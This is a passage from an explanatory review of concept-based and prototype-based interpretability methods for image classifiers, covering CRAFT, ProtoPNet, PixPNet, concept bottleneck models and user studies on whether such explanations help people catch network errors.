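If a concept is hard to understand, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops where it is strongest and repeats the factorisation in an earlier layer, where the network may still represent the concept's parts separately. In an odd-one-out test with five crops from one class, participants without expertise in machine learning did better with these sub-concepts (67%) than with the original concepts (61%). Experts' scores rose from 70% to 75%, but this could be due to chance. In a separate study, CRAFT helped people predict a classifier's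 answers in two of three scenarios.

CRAFT also draws a heat map for each concept by tracing the concept's amount back to the pixels. For example, a ResNet50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as a shovel, and an ordinary heat map didn't explain the mistake. CRAFT's two most influential concepts were dirt and ski pants of the kind people wear to clear snow, both of which are common in pictures of shovels. This explanation is plausible, but "ski pants" is the researchers' interpretation of the crops, and they would need to edit the pants out of the photograph to confirm the explanation.

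### Concepts with more than one direction

ACE's three ocean surfaces may be variants of a single concept that one direction cannot represent. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (2023) therefore lets a concept have several directions, which span a subspace of the layer. It cuts up the layer's activations instead of the image, treating the list of activations at each position as a piece. A clustering method groups lists that lie in the same subspace, and the main directions of each group become the concept. Everything outside these subspaces goes into an extra component.

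Suppose the first of three units responds to powdery snow, the second to icy snow, and the third to something unknown. MCD could treat the first two directions as a single concept, "snow". If the activations are (3, 2, 1) and the class weights are (1, 2, 1), snow contributes 3 + 4 = 7 to the class score and the third direction contributes 1. Only linear steps follow this layer, so these contributions add up to the full score of 8. MCD also maps where the concept is present in the image and where it contributes to the class score.

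MCD needed significantly fewer concepts than methods with one direction per concept to account for the same share of a prediction. But each of its concepts can contain more variants, so the shorter list is simpler only if people see the variants within each concept as related.

### Does the arrangement of the pieces matter?

A list of pieces doesn't show how they fit together. VRX, which Ge and colleagues introduced in 2021, adds this information by organising the concepts it finds into a graph, where the nodes are concepts and the edges describe how pairs of them relate in the image. For a car, the graph could record that the wheels are below the windows. Such a graph explains a decision better than a list does only if the classifier uses these relations.

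Several experiments suggest that CNNs can often recognize objects without the usual spatial relations between their parts. Ghorbani and colleagues placed examples of a class's four most important concepts at random on a blank image, and made 100 such images for each of 100 classes. The network classified more than 80% of these images correctly for 20 of the classes, and over 40% for more than half of the classes, compared with 0.1% expected from guessing.

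In *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025) ran a similar test on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. For each class, they took 500 images that a ResNet50 assigned to it. They weighted the activations in the last convolutional layer by how much each position supported the class, then used NMF to extract four concepts. Next, they cut every ImageNet training image into nine crops, found the crop that best matched each concept, and stacked the four crops into one image. The network assigned this image to the intended class for 996 of the classes.

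Some of the crops might have been enough on their own for the network to recognize the class, so the researchers repeated the test using only crops that the network did not assign to the class. The network still classified the stack correctly in 911 of the 1,000 cases. For basketball, it had classified one of the four separate crops as a jack-o'-lantern, two as volleyballs and one as a horizontal bar, but it classified the stack as basketball with a probability of 0.96. Two of the crops, a numbered jersey and feet on the floor of a sports hall, were enough for a probability of 0.87.

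The network's structure helps explain this. A ResNet50 averages its last activation maps over all positions, so the score of a stack is roughly the average of the scores of its crops. Suppose one crop scores 5 for basketball, 6 for volleyball and 1 for horizontal bar, and another scores 5, 1 and 6. The network would not classify either crop as basketball on its own, but the average scores are 5, 3.5 and 3.5, so it classifies the stack as basketball, the only class that scores high on both crops.

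The result is strong evidence that this network often doesn't need the normal arrangement of large parts, though not that it ignores arrangement altogether. Each crop keeps its internal structure, such as the digits on a jersey, and the earlier layers can respond to how neighbouring shapes fit together. The researchers also chose the best match for each concept from 11.5 million crops, so the stacks contain unusually clear evidence. A direct test would be to rearrange the parts of ordinary photographs and measure how far the score falls.

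Networks also respond differently. When Herdt and Otero Baguer ran the stricter test on 100 classes, the stack worked for 86% of them with a smaller ResNet34, and for 86% with a ResNet50 trained to resist adversarial attacks.

Similar classes can also share nearly all their pieces. The network classified the stack for "Alaskan malamute" as a Siberian husky. The researchers then extracted concepts from the activations that best separated the two breeds, and the network assigned the new stack a probability of 0.81 for malamute. They recommend discarding any explanation whose stack fails the test.

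### Are the pieces too unlike photographs?

ACE's grey padding produces images unlike those the network saw in training. A piece's activations may therefore partly reflect the padding or the sharp outline around the piece, and ACE could cluster pieces by shape rather than content. The same problem affects the images with concepts scattered over a blank background, although an unfamiliar background should make it harder for the network to find the right class.

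CRAFT avoids padding by using square crops, because modern networks are often trained on crops. However, Bianchi, Campi and colleagues object in *Activation-Based Concept Extraction for Explainability in Image Classification* that random crops can split a concept in two or land on parts of the picture that the network doesn't use. Their method, ABC, places the crops where the network is active. For each image, it groups similar activation maps into three to eight combined maps and cuts one rectangle around the most active area of each. It processes the rectangles at their original proportions, because squashing them into squares could distort them.

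In their comparison, ABC's concepts were more coherent and easier to understand than those of other methods, but about as faithful to the network. Better crops therefore seem to make explanations easier to understand more than they make them faithful. This fits Melander and colleagues' finding that strong activation need not mean a large effect on the output.

Mazini Rodrigues, Boutry and Najman (2023), in *Unsupervised discovery of Interpretable Visual Concepts*, raise a different objection, that ACE will miss any concept absent from the images it cuts up. They instead record which patch of each image most activates each of the network's units, and group units with similar records into one concept. But these records still depend on the chosen images. Two units can also respond to different things in the same place, such as the shape of an ear and its fur.

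### Names and repeated runs

None of these methods names the concepts it finds. Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024) note in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* that concepts found without labels may be impossible to interpret, and that a person still has to label them. Users can instead work directly with the example pieces, which avoids giving a cluster the wrong name, but they may see different things in the same pieces. In ACE's naming test, 19 of the 30 participants described one cluster as a human or person, and 8 described it as a face or head. These descriptions suggest different explanations, and the first could mislead users if the network responds only to faces.

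The results can also change from run to run, because TCAV's direction depends on which random photographs are used for contrast. Even a meaningless set of examples produces some direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with new random photographs, and accept a concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5. In one layer, this removed a misleading result that linked dots to zebras. *FastCAV* (2025) computes the directions faster, which makes such repetition quicker. Its method gave similar results to the standard one in TCAV and also worked in ACE.

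The test is useful but lenient. With 500 runs and a standard deviation of 0.2, an average score of 0.53 passes, even though it means the concept counts in favour of the class in barely more than half of the pictures. The test also keeps the user's concept examples fixed, but Ramaswamy and colleagues found that changing them can alter the concept's direction almost completely.

NMF has no single correct solution. The usual procedure alternates between improving $U$ and improving $W$, and stops when small changes no longer improve the solution, even though a better one may exist. The number of concepts also matters, because adding one can change all the others. Bianchi and colleagues try a range of numbers and choose the one that makes the pieces within each concept most similar. They then discard incoherent concepts and merge near-duplicates, which left 4 to 12 concepts per class. Users therefore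 don't have to pick a number arbitrarily, but the most coherent concepts may not be the ones the network relies on.

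## Can a network dissect the image as it decides?

ACE and CRAFT look for concepts after a classifier has been trained, so they can return concepts that the classifier doesn't use. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) tried to avoid this in *This Looks Like That* by making the concepts part of the classification. Their network, ProtoPNet (prototypical part network), compares patches of an image with stored examples, or prototypes, and computes its class scores only from how well they match. They describe the network as dissecting the image like a birdwatcher explaining an identification, who might point out that the bird's head looks like that of a typical clay-colored sparrow.

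### From patches to a class score

Chen and colleagues tested ProtoPNet mainly on CUB-200-2011, a set of photographs of 200 bird species. The network starts with the convolutional layers of an ordinary CNN, such as VGG-16 or ResNet-34, and adds two small layers. Together, these layers turn a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 positions. Each position has a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers that describes one patch of the picture.

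A prototype is a list of the same length. Each species has ten prototypes, so the network stores 2,000. It compares every prototype $p_j$ with each of the 49 patches $z$ by computing the squared distance $d=\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2$, and turns the distance into a similarity:

$$s=\log\frac{d+1}{d+\epsilon}$$

The small constant ε keeps the similarity finite when the distance is zero. If ε is 0.0001, a perfect match gives a similarity of 9.2, a squared distance of 0.01 gives 4.6, and a squared distance of 1 gives 0.7. The similarity rises steeply for very close matches and is never negative.

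For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities. It therefore registers how well the best patch matches, but not where that patch is or how many others match. The last layer multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds the products to get the score of class *c*:

$$\text{score}_c=\sum_j w_{c,j}\,s_j$$

Chen and colleagues present this sum as a score sheet. For a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, they list three prototypes for the correct species and three for the red-cockaded woodpecker. The "remaining terms" below are the total minus the listed points.

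| Prototype | Similarity | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-bellied 1 (head) | 6.499 | 1.180 | 7.669 |
| Red-bellied 2 (wing) | 4.392 | 1.127 | 4.950 |
| Red-bellied 3 | 3.890 | 1.108 | 4.310 |
| Remaining terms | | | 15.807 |
| **Red-bellied total** | | | **32.736** |
| Red-cockaded 1 | 2.452 | 1.046 | 2.565 |
| Red-cockaded 2 | 2.125 | 1.091 | 2.318 |
| Red-cockaded 3 | 1.945 | 1.069 | 2.079 |
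| Remaining terms | | | 9.924 |
| **Red-cockaded total** | | | **16.886** |

The red-bellied woodpecker leads by about 16 points, and the listed prototypes account for 10 of them. But nearly half of the winning score comes from terms that the short version of the sheet leaves out.

### How the network learns its prototypes

Training uses only the name of the species in each picture, so nobody has to label heads or wings. It has three stages, which can be repeated.

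The first stage trains the convolutional layers and the prototypes together. The weights of the last layer stay fixed at 1 between a species and its own prototypes, and at −0.5 between a species and all other prototypes. Training minimises

$$\text{classification error}+\lambda_1\,\text{Clst}+\lambda_2\,\text{Sep}$$

The cluster cost, Clst, is the smallest squared distance between any patch of a training picture and any prototype of the correct species, averaged over all training pictures. The separation cost, Sep, is minus the same average for prototypes of the wrong species. Reducing both costs during training pulls at least one patch of each picture towards a prototype of its own species and pushes all patches away from the prototypes of other species. A prototype for plain brown feathers would raise the separation cost because many species have such feathers.

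After the first stage, a prototype is a list of numbers that may not match any real picture. The second stage replaces each prototype with the closest patch from a training picture of the same species. The software can then display a photograph for each prototype.

This replacement could change the network's predictions. Chen and colleagues prove that a correct prediction stays the same if the prototypes move only slightly and the correct species has a large enough lead. With ten prototypes per species, the required lead is 14 to 16 points, depending on how far the prototypes move. The lead in the woodpecker example is about that large, so the guarantee covers only confident predictions.

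The third stage adjusts only the last layer's weights. It pushes the weights that started at −0.5 towards zero, so that the network relies less on arguments such as "this is a sparrow because it doesn't look like a woodpecker".

### Accuracy compared with ordinary networks

Chen and colleagues compared each ProtoPNet with an ordinary network built on the same CNN and trained on the same bird pictures:

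| CNN | ProtoPNet | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1% | 74.6% |
| VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% |

ProtoPNet was more accurate with the two VGG networks and lost between 0.3 and 3.5 percentage points with the others. On Stanford Cars, a collection of 196 car models, the difference was at most 3%. Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8% on birds and 91.4% on cars. But the combined network has 30 prototypes per class, and combining three ordinary networks would probably improve their accuracy too.

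The bird results also depend on cropping. The pictures in the table were cropped to boxes that people drew around the birds. On whole pictures, three individual ProtoPNets reached only 72.7%, 74.4% and 75.7% accuracy. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues, 2024) also reports that the original code uses accuracy on the test pictures to guide training, so the published ProtoPNet figures are probably somewhat too high.

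### Is the explanation the computation?

Chen and colleagues claim that ProtoPNet's explanations "are actually used during classification and are not created posthoc". Unlike an IBD explanation, a ProtoPNet explanation also has no unexplained residual.

The claim is correct for the arithmetic, since anyone who has all the similarities and weights can recompute the class score exactly. But the similarities come from layers that are as hard to understand as those of any other CNN.

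The network compares lists of numbers, but users see only a rectangle on the new picture next to a patch from a training picture, and they have to work out what the two have in common. This explains the network's choice of species only if what the network treats as similar also looks similar to people, and if the rectangle contains the pixels that produced the similarity.

Chen and colleagues offer some evidence on the first condition. The patches closest to a prototype generally showed the same thing, such as the heads of black-footed albatrosses or the yellow wing stripes of golden-winged warblers. Prototypes whose closest patches came from a mixture of species usually showed background, and the software can remove these prototypes automatically.

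### When the network and people disagree about similarity

*This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) showed that ProtoPNet can give high similarity scores to patches that look different to people, and low scores to patches that look alike.

In their first experiment, they took a correctly classified photograph of a bird and a prototype that closely matched one part of it, such as the head. They then changed some pixels by at most 8 of 255 colour steps to lower the prototype's similarity to the head and raise its similarity to the stomach. People could not see the difference, but the network now matched the head prototype to the stomach, while still naming the right species.

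Hoffmann and colleagues measured how often this works by attacking the five best-matching prototypes in each of 200 photographs. At least one prototype moved to a different patch in 99.5% of the photographs with a ResNet-18 and in 93.0% with a ResNet-34. A move to any other patch counted, so not every move was as absurd as the one from head to stomach.

Training the network on attacked pictures made it more robust but much less accurate:

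| CNN | Attack success, normal training | Attack success, robust training | Accuracy, normal training | Accuracy, robust training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 99.5% | 34.0% | 75.8% | 56.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 93.0% | 27.0% | 79.6% | 58.8% |

Carefully designed noise can fool most neural networks, as Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge. This experiment therefore doesn't show that the matches are wrong in ordinary photographs.

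Their second experiment is more worrying because the problem it shows could arise by accident. They saved the training pictures of 100 of the 200 species as heavily compressed JPEG files, as might happen if the pictures came from different sources. People barely notice the difference. The three networks were 80% to 82% accurate when the test pictures had the same compression as the training pictures, but only 45% to 50% accurate on uncompressed ones. The networks probably used the compression as a clue to which half of the species a bird belonged to.

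The explanations didn't reveal that the match depended on image compression. For a compressed picture, the user would see a head matched with a similar head. When Hoffmann and colleagues gave the network the uncompressed version of the picture, the similarity score fell sharply, although the two versions look almost the same to a person. The score sheet was still an accurate record of the calculation, but a user would have wrongly concluded that the shape or colour of the head was responsible for the match.

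This problem was easier to reduce. When the researchers compressed a random half of the training pictures, regardless of species, accuracy on uncompressed pictures was between 76.3% and 77.7%, close to that of networks trained on clean pictures (75.8% to 79.6%). The similarities also became less erratic, though some of the problem remained. But developers can use this fix only if they already suspect that compression is the problem.

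Another approach is to find out which property makes two patches similar. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds explanations to the prototypes that ProtoPNet has learned. This addresses the right question, but the explanations are again made after training. LucidPPN, a later network, is designed to separate features such as colour and shape within the network, but *OPAL* (2026) points out that LucidPPN depends on another model to find the parts first.

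### Does the rectangle show the right part of the picture?

The software draws the rectangle by enlarging one prototype's 7 by 7 grid of similarities to the size of the picture and enclosing the highest 5% of the values. Carmichael and colleagues object to the rectangle's position and size.

Enlarging the grid assumes that its top right cell describes the top right of the picture, but the class scores don't depend on this. If we swapped the grid's rows and columns, each prototype's highest similarity and the prediction would stay the same, but the rectangle would move. Convolutional layers tend to preserve the layout of a picture, so this objection alone doesn't show that the rectangles are usually in the wrong place.

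The objection to the rectangles' size is stronger. Each cell depends on an area of the picture called its receptive field. In most networks used for ProtoPNet and its successors, the average receptive field covers the whole picture, and even in VGG-19 it covers about 70%. A rectangle around a woodpecker's head may therefore leave out pixels that affected the similarity, such as those of the tree trunk.

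A receptive field shows which pixels can affect a cell, not how much each one does, so the head could still matter most. But the risk is real, because Wang and Lu found that a cue's influence spreads far in later layers. Carmichael and colleagues also cite *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (2023) as evidence that the displayed locations are poor.

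PixPNet (pixel-grounded prototypical part network) cuts the CNN off at an earlier layer, where the receptive fields are smaller. It calculates each cell's receptive field exactly and displays that area instead of a rectangle from an enlarged grid. This guarantees that nothing outside the displayed area affected the similarity.

To compare the two kinds of map, the researchers started with a picture of random pixels and restored the original pixels in the order that each map ranked them. In a network whose average receptive field was 9.7% of the picture, restoring 13.0% of the pixels in the new map's order was enough to recover the original similarity. With the enlarged grid's order, it took 84.1%, which is strong evidence that the grid ranks the relevant pixels badly.

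Smaller receptive fields reduce accuracy, as the results on uncropped bird pictures show:

| CNN used in PixPNet | Average receptive field | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt | 100% | 81.8% |
| VGG-19 | 70.4% | 80.1% |
| VGG-16 | 52.5% | 79.8% |
| VGG-13, later layer | 33.5% | 78.1% |
| VGG-13, earlier layer | 9.7% | 75.3% |

In the most accurate version, the prototypes depend on the whole picture, so by the researchers' own argument it doesn't identify parts. Limiting the receptive field to about a tenth of the picture lowers accuracy by 6.4 percentage points, although some of this drop may come from the change of CNN. On Stanford Cars, Carmichael and colleagues report 86.4% accuracy when the receptive field covers 70.4% of the picture and 80.1% when it covers 15.8%, compared with 87.4% for a ProtoPNet trained on cropped pictures.

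The loss of accuracy looks smaller when PixPNet is compared with ProtoPNet on whole bird pictures. The PixPNet version with the smallest receptive field in the table is about as accurate as the best individual ProtoPNet (75.7%). But PixPNet also measures distance differently and removes duplicate prototypes, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the receptive field.

PixPNet also shortens the explanation by adding up the ten similarities for each species without weights. A full ProtoPNet explanation of one class score has 4,000 numbers, because each of the 2,000 prototypes has a similarity and a weight. Carmichael and colleagues cite HIVE, a user study, as evidence that such explanations overwhelm people.

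Better localisation doesn't guarantee that a prototype represents a single part. Carmichael and colleagues counted a prototype as consistent if its displayed area contained the same body part in at least 80% of the pictures where that part was visible. In a PixPNet with a 9.7% receptive field, 66.9% of prototypes were consistent, compared with 24.9% in a ProtoPNet, but a third still failed the test. PixPNet's prototypes were also less stable than ProtoPNet's when the researchers added noise (45.0% against 58.9%).

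Prototypical Relevance Propagation, an older fix, leaves the network unchanged, so accuracy doesn't drop. It passes a prototype's similarity back to the pixels, much as CRP does with a class score. On a ResNet-18, recovering the similarity took 25.4% of the pixels with its maps, compared with 96.8% with the enlarged grid and 4.1% with PixPNet's method. On a ResNet-50, it took all the pixels with Prototypical Relevance Propagation's maps.

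### Repeated evidence and newer prototype networks

The ten prototypes of a species give separate reasons only if they represent different things. *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026) reports that prototypes tend to collapse onto the one region that best distinguishes a class. If six of the woodpecker's prototypes matched its red head, the score sheet would count the same evidence six times.

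Many successors to ProtoPNet add penalties to the training objective to keep prototypes apart. *This Looks Distinctly Like That* argues that penalties are not enough and that the space in which the network compares patches needs a different geometry. It uses Stiefel geometry, which describes sets of directions at right angles to one another. *Diverse by Design* (2026) instead assigns prototypes one to one and trains the network to favour the image's foreground.

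These methods should reduce repetition, but they don't remove Hoffmann and colleagues' objection. Two directions in the network can be at right angles even when one responds to the colour of a head and the other to the texture of the same head. Prototypes that are distinct in the network may therefore look like repetitions to a person.

Other recent work aims to simplify training. *OPAL* criticises ProtoPNet's separate training stages and the many penalties that developers have to balance in its successors. It trains the whole network at once, as developers do with an ordinary CNN. *ProtoMask* (2025) uses segmentation to guide prototype learning.

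*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) suggests that ProtoPNet's third training stage doesn't always achieve its purpose. The ratio of negative to positive weights in the last layer was 0.46 on one dataset and 0.95 on another, so the network still used a lot of evidence against classes. A user who sees only the matching prototypes would miss this. PIPNet, a later design, had a ratio of 0.00 on both datasets and was slightly more accurate on the first (91.4% against 90.0%).

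A prototype network can also be accurate when its prototypes make no sense. *Birds look like cars* (2025) describes a deliberately manipulated network that classified bird species with 85% accuracy by comparing the birds with pictures of cars.

### Naming the concepts in advance

Concept bottleneck models, introduced by Koh and colleagues, also build the explanation into the decision, but they use named concepts instead of example patches. As Nguyen and colleagues explain, one part of the model predicts whether each concept is present in the picture, and a second, simpler part predicts the class from those concepts alone. In a chest X-ray, the concepts might include an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. If the model detects fluid where there is none, a doctor can correct that value and see whether the diagnosis changes. ProtoPNet has no named values to correct, but it shows locations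 in the picture, which the original concept bottleneck models don't. People have to label the concepts across a large set of training pictures, and predicting from the concepts alone can reduce accuracy. Label-free versions therefore use models such as CLIP to match pictures with a written list of concepts, while post-hoc versions add the concepts to a network that has already been trained. Even with named concepts, the explanation can mislead, because Margeloiu and colleagues found that these models sometimes exploit shortcuts in the data instead of using the concepts as people intended.

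## Does dissection help people catch errors better than a heat map does?

Prototype networks and concept bottleneck models should let people check a decision as well as read an explanation of it. Some studies test this by asking participants to predict a network's answer for a new picture, and others by asking them whether a given answer is right. A third kind of study gives participants a faulty network, such as a classifier that recognises wolves by the snow around them, and measures whether they find the fault.

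Doing well on one of these tests doesn't guarantee doing well on another. Someone who knows that the classifier outputs "wolf" whenever it detects snow can predict its outputs, but may not be able to tell whether the animal in a snowy picture is a wolf.

### Predicting the network's answer

Fel and colleagues tested whether CRAFT, which extracts concepts from a network's activations, helps people predict a classifier's answers. They recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed each only one kind of explanation. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the classifier's answers and the explanations. They then predicted the classifier's answers for seven new pictures without explanations, but could look back at the earlier examples.

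The study covered three scenarios. The first used pictures of huskies and wolves and a biased classifier. The second used leaves, which untrained people find hard to tell apart. The third used kit foxes and red foxes, to test whether explanations help people understand complex mistakes. The table gives the average share of correct predictions over the three rounds:

| Explanation during training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
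|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Grad-CAM heat map | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| Best of six heat-map methods | 82.5% | 85.0% | 60.0% |
| ACE concepts | 71.0% | 78.6% | 47.0% |
| CRAFT concepts | 84.8% | 84.6% | 52.8% |
| CRAFT concepts, each with a heat map | 94.5% | 86.1% | 52.2% |

The husky result is good evidence that dissection can help, since the full version of CRAFT beat Grad-CAM by 12 percentage points. But CRAFT's concepts alone beat it by only 2 points, so most of the advantage came from adding where each concept was in the picture. ACE, which also uses concepts, did worse than Grad-CAM in all three scenarios, so concepts are not always better than heat maps.

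For leaves, CRAFT's lead over the best heat map was 1.1 points, which could easily be chance, as the CRAFT group had 32 people who made 21 predictions each. For foxes, no method clearly beat having no explanation, and people who saw CRAFT's explanations did about 8 points worse than people who saw none. This is discouraging because the fox scenario was the one about understanding mistakes.

Differences between participants could also explain part of the gap. Fel and colleagues list participants only for ACE and the two versions of CRAFT, with 22 to 32 people in each group. The other results apparently come from an earlier experiment with 1,150 people. Its eight conditions match the six heat-map methods and two comparison groups in the published table.

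*Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a thesis, still uses this experiment to show CRAFT's practical value. Other recent studies have tested whether people recognise the concepts, which is an easier task. In *ConEx* (2026), 58 participants matched a highlighted concept with one of five candidate explanations and described the concepts they recognised in one or two words. *LLEXICORP* (2025) asked people to rate written descriptions of a CNN's concepts. In only 61% of responses, people agreed that the highlighted areas showed the concept, and they agreed less often for less important concepts.

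People probably need to recognise a concept before they can use it to predict the model's answer, but recognising it isn't enough. The best available evidence on prediction is therefore CRAFT's mixed result, a large gain for one biased classifier and none for the fox images.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) compared heat maps with prototype networks on the same tasks. They ran 19 studies with 50 people each, 950 in total, again recruiting participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Most participants knew little about machine learning.

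Two of the four methods, Grad-CAM and BagNet, produce heat maps. BagNet is a network that scores small regions of a picture separately and adds up the scores. The other two are ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. ProtoTree is a prototype network that decides in a series of yes-or-no steps.

In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible answers and had to choose the right answer, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The researchers hid the class names so that participants had to rely on the explanations. These are the results for bird pictures:

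| Method | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Right answer chosen from four, network right | Right answer chosen from four, network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% | not tested |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% | not tested |

With every method, participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions. They caught more errors with ProtoPNet than with Grad-CAM, but ProtoPNet was still far from reliable. If half of the predictions had been right, participants would have judged about 60% of all predictions correctly with ProtoPNet and 53% with Grad-CAM.

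Something other than the prototypes may explain the difference. People in the ProtoPNet study also rated how similar each prototype was to the matching part of the picture, which may have made them look more carefully. They took about twice as long as people in the Grad-CAM studies (13.6 minutes against 6.9). The methods also explain different networks, and some networks' mistakes may be easier to spot.

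Grad-CAM did better than ProtoPNet in the distinction task when the network was right. When the network was wrong, people who saw Grad-CAM's maps found the right answer about as often as by guessing, yet they could identify the network's answer 53.6% of the time. The maps therefore gave them some information about the network's answer, but did not help them see that it was wrong.

Kim and colleagues did not run the distinction task with the prototype networks' wrong predictions, so HIVE doesn't show which kind of explanation better helps people replace a wrong answer with the right one. They also compared people's similarity ratings with the networks'. The correlation was only 0.06 for ProtoTree, and there was no significant relationship for ProtoPNet. This supports Hoffmann and colleagues' claim that a network can rate patches as similar when they don't look alike to people.

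*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE did not present prototype networks as they work. HIVE hid the similarity scores and separated the prototypes by class, although many such networks use the scores and compare prototypes across classes. Participants also had to give fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, on which opinions can differ widely. These are fair objections to judging prototype networks by HIVE's results. But Kim and colleagues simplified the explanations because the full versions had overwhelmed people in pilot studies, so a complete explanation might be more accurate but still less useful.

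HIVE tested prototypes, but *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) tested named concepts that participants could correct. Experts who worked with these concepts made the right decision 75% of the time, compared with 81.7% for experts who also had heat maps. The study was too small to rule out chance (*p* = 0.09), but the result fits the husky experiment, in which people also did best with concepts and locations together.

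Correcting concepts did not significantly improve people's accuracy in that study, and it sometimes led them to trust the model too much. Among non-experts, it helped only those working with an inaccurate model. Current evidence therefore doesn't show that concepts alone help people tell right answers from wrong ones better than heat maps do, or that either helps reliably.

### Noticing a fault without a warning

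A network can also be right for a bad reason. For example, it might recognise a disease by a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray, and then fail at a hospital that uses different tags. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations reveal such faults to someone who doesn't know what to look for.

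The researchers trained networks to rely on a visible tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. A network counted as faulty if adding the cue made it switch to a particular class for more than 85% of pictures. A normal network switched for fewer than 10%.

In their user study, 200 people judged a dog-breed classifier, and about half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one group about possible misleading cues but not the other. Participants saw SmoothGrad heat maps, TCAV scores for chosen concepts, the training pictures that most influenced a prediction, or only the predictions. They then rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the classifier for use. These are the median ratings:

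| What participants saw | Normal network, no warning | Faulty network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Faulty network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, people did not clearly reject the faulty network with any method. Heat maps and TCAV both lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, so they may have made people more cautious, but a rating of 3 would not necessarily stop people from using the network. With a warning, only the people who saw TCAV scores rejected it.

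This favours concepts over heat maps, but only once somebody suspects the fault. If nobody tests "hospital tag", the TCAV scores for the other concepts do not reveal the problem. Adebayo and colleagues found no significant difference in those scores between normal and faulty networks. TCAV was also poor at detecting the blurred background, even when they tested for it.

Heat maps often highlighted the tag even when the network did not rely on it, so a developer could waste time fixing a fault that doesn't exist. TCAV was less prone to this error.

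Methods that find concepts without a list could help when nobody knows the cue. Adebayo and colleagues expect ACE to find a tag, which its software can cut out as a separate piece, but not a blur. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues after all. Like Adebayo and colleagues, it compares explanations from networks with and without the fault. A measurable difference is encouraging, but a person who has only the faulty network can't make that comparison and may not notice anything odd.

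### Finding a planted trigger

*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li et al., 2023) planted 12 faults in an ImageNet classifier and tested whether people could identify what triggered them. One fault made the network tend to answer "cicada" for pictures containing a fork. Since the researchers knew every trigger, they could check each answer.

They first tested 16 heat-map methods on pictures that already contained a trigger. Most highlighted it little or no better than an edge detector, which doesn't use the network. The comparison was automatic and had no participants.

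They then tested nine methods that generate or select images to show what would activate a class or unit, without needing pictures that contain the trigger. For each fault, participants looked at the resulting images and chose the trigger from eight options. The researchers surveyed 1,000 people, 100 for each method and 100 for all nine combined. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and participants averaged no more than 50% with any single method. No method worked for faults triggered by a change in the style of the whole picture.

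In a comparison directly relevant to dissection, Casper and colleagues chose the ten inner units whose activation most increased the score of the affected class, and generated images for each unit. These images helped people less than images generated for the class score. The researchers suggest that several units together usually detect a trigger, and that images for single units show many irrelevant things. This fits the evidence that concepts are often spread over several units, but they did not test concept directions or methods like CRAFT.

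The benchmark may also make the task too easy. A planted fault usually creates a strong link between the trigger and the answer. The correct trigger is always one of the eight options, and developers looking for a real fault don't have such a list.

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that competitors set a new record on the benchmark, but that helping people diagnose these faults reliably remains difficult. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) has people mark suspicious concepts so that developers can remove them and retrain the model. The participants knew they were looking for misleading concepts, and for one of the two models the researchers had added some candidates to the list of concepts. The task is therefore closer to Adebayo and colleagues' study with a warning than to finding an unknown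 fault.

Concepts currently help most when people already have a suspicion to test. Researchers have not shown that people can reliably use either concepts or heat maps to find faults they did not expect.

### What radiologists found in mammogram networks

In medicine, experts can compare a network's units with signs they already use. Wu, Peck and colleagues (2018) did this in *Expert identification of visual primitives used by CNNs during mammogram classification* for four CNNs trained to detect cancer in mammograms (breast X-rays). The training labels recorded only whether a patch contained a cancerous lesion, not what kind of sign it showed.

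The researchers used network dissection to display the patches that most activated each unit. Two breast radiologists and a medical physicist, rather than an automatic labeller, then described any pattern they recognised in the patches. The researchers compared the experts' descriptions of 134 units with BI-RADS, the standard vocabulary for describing mammograms.

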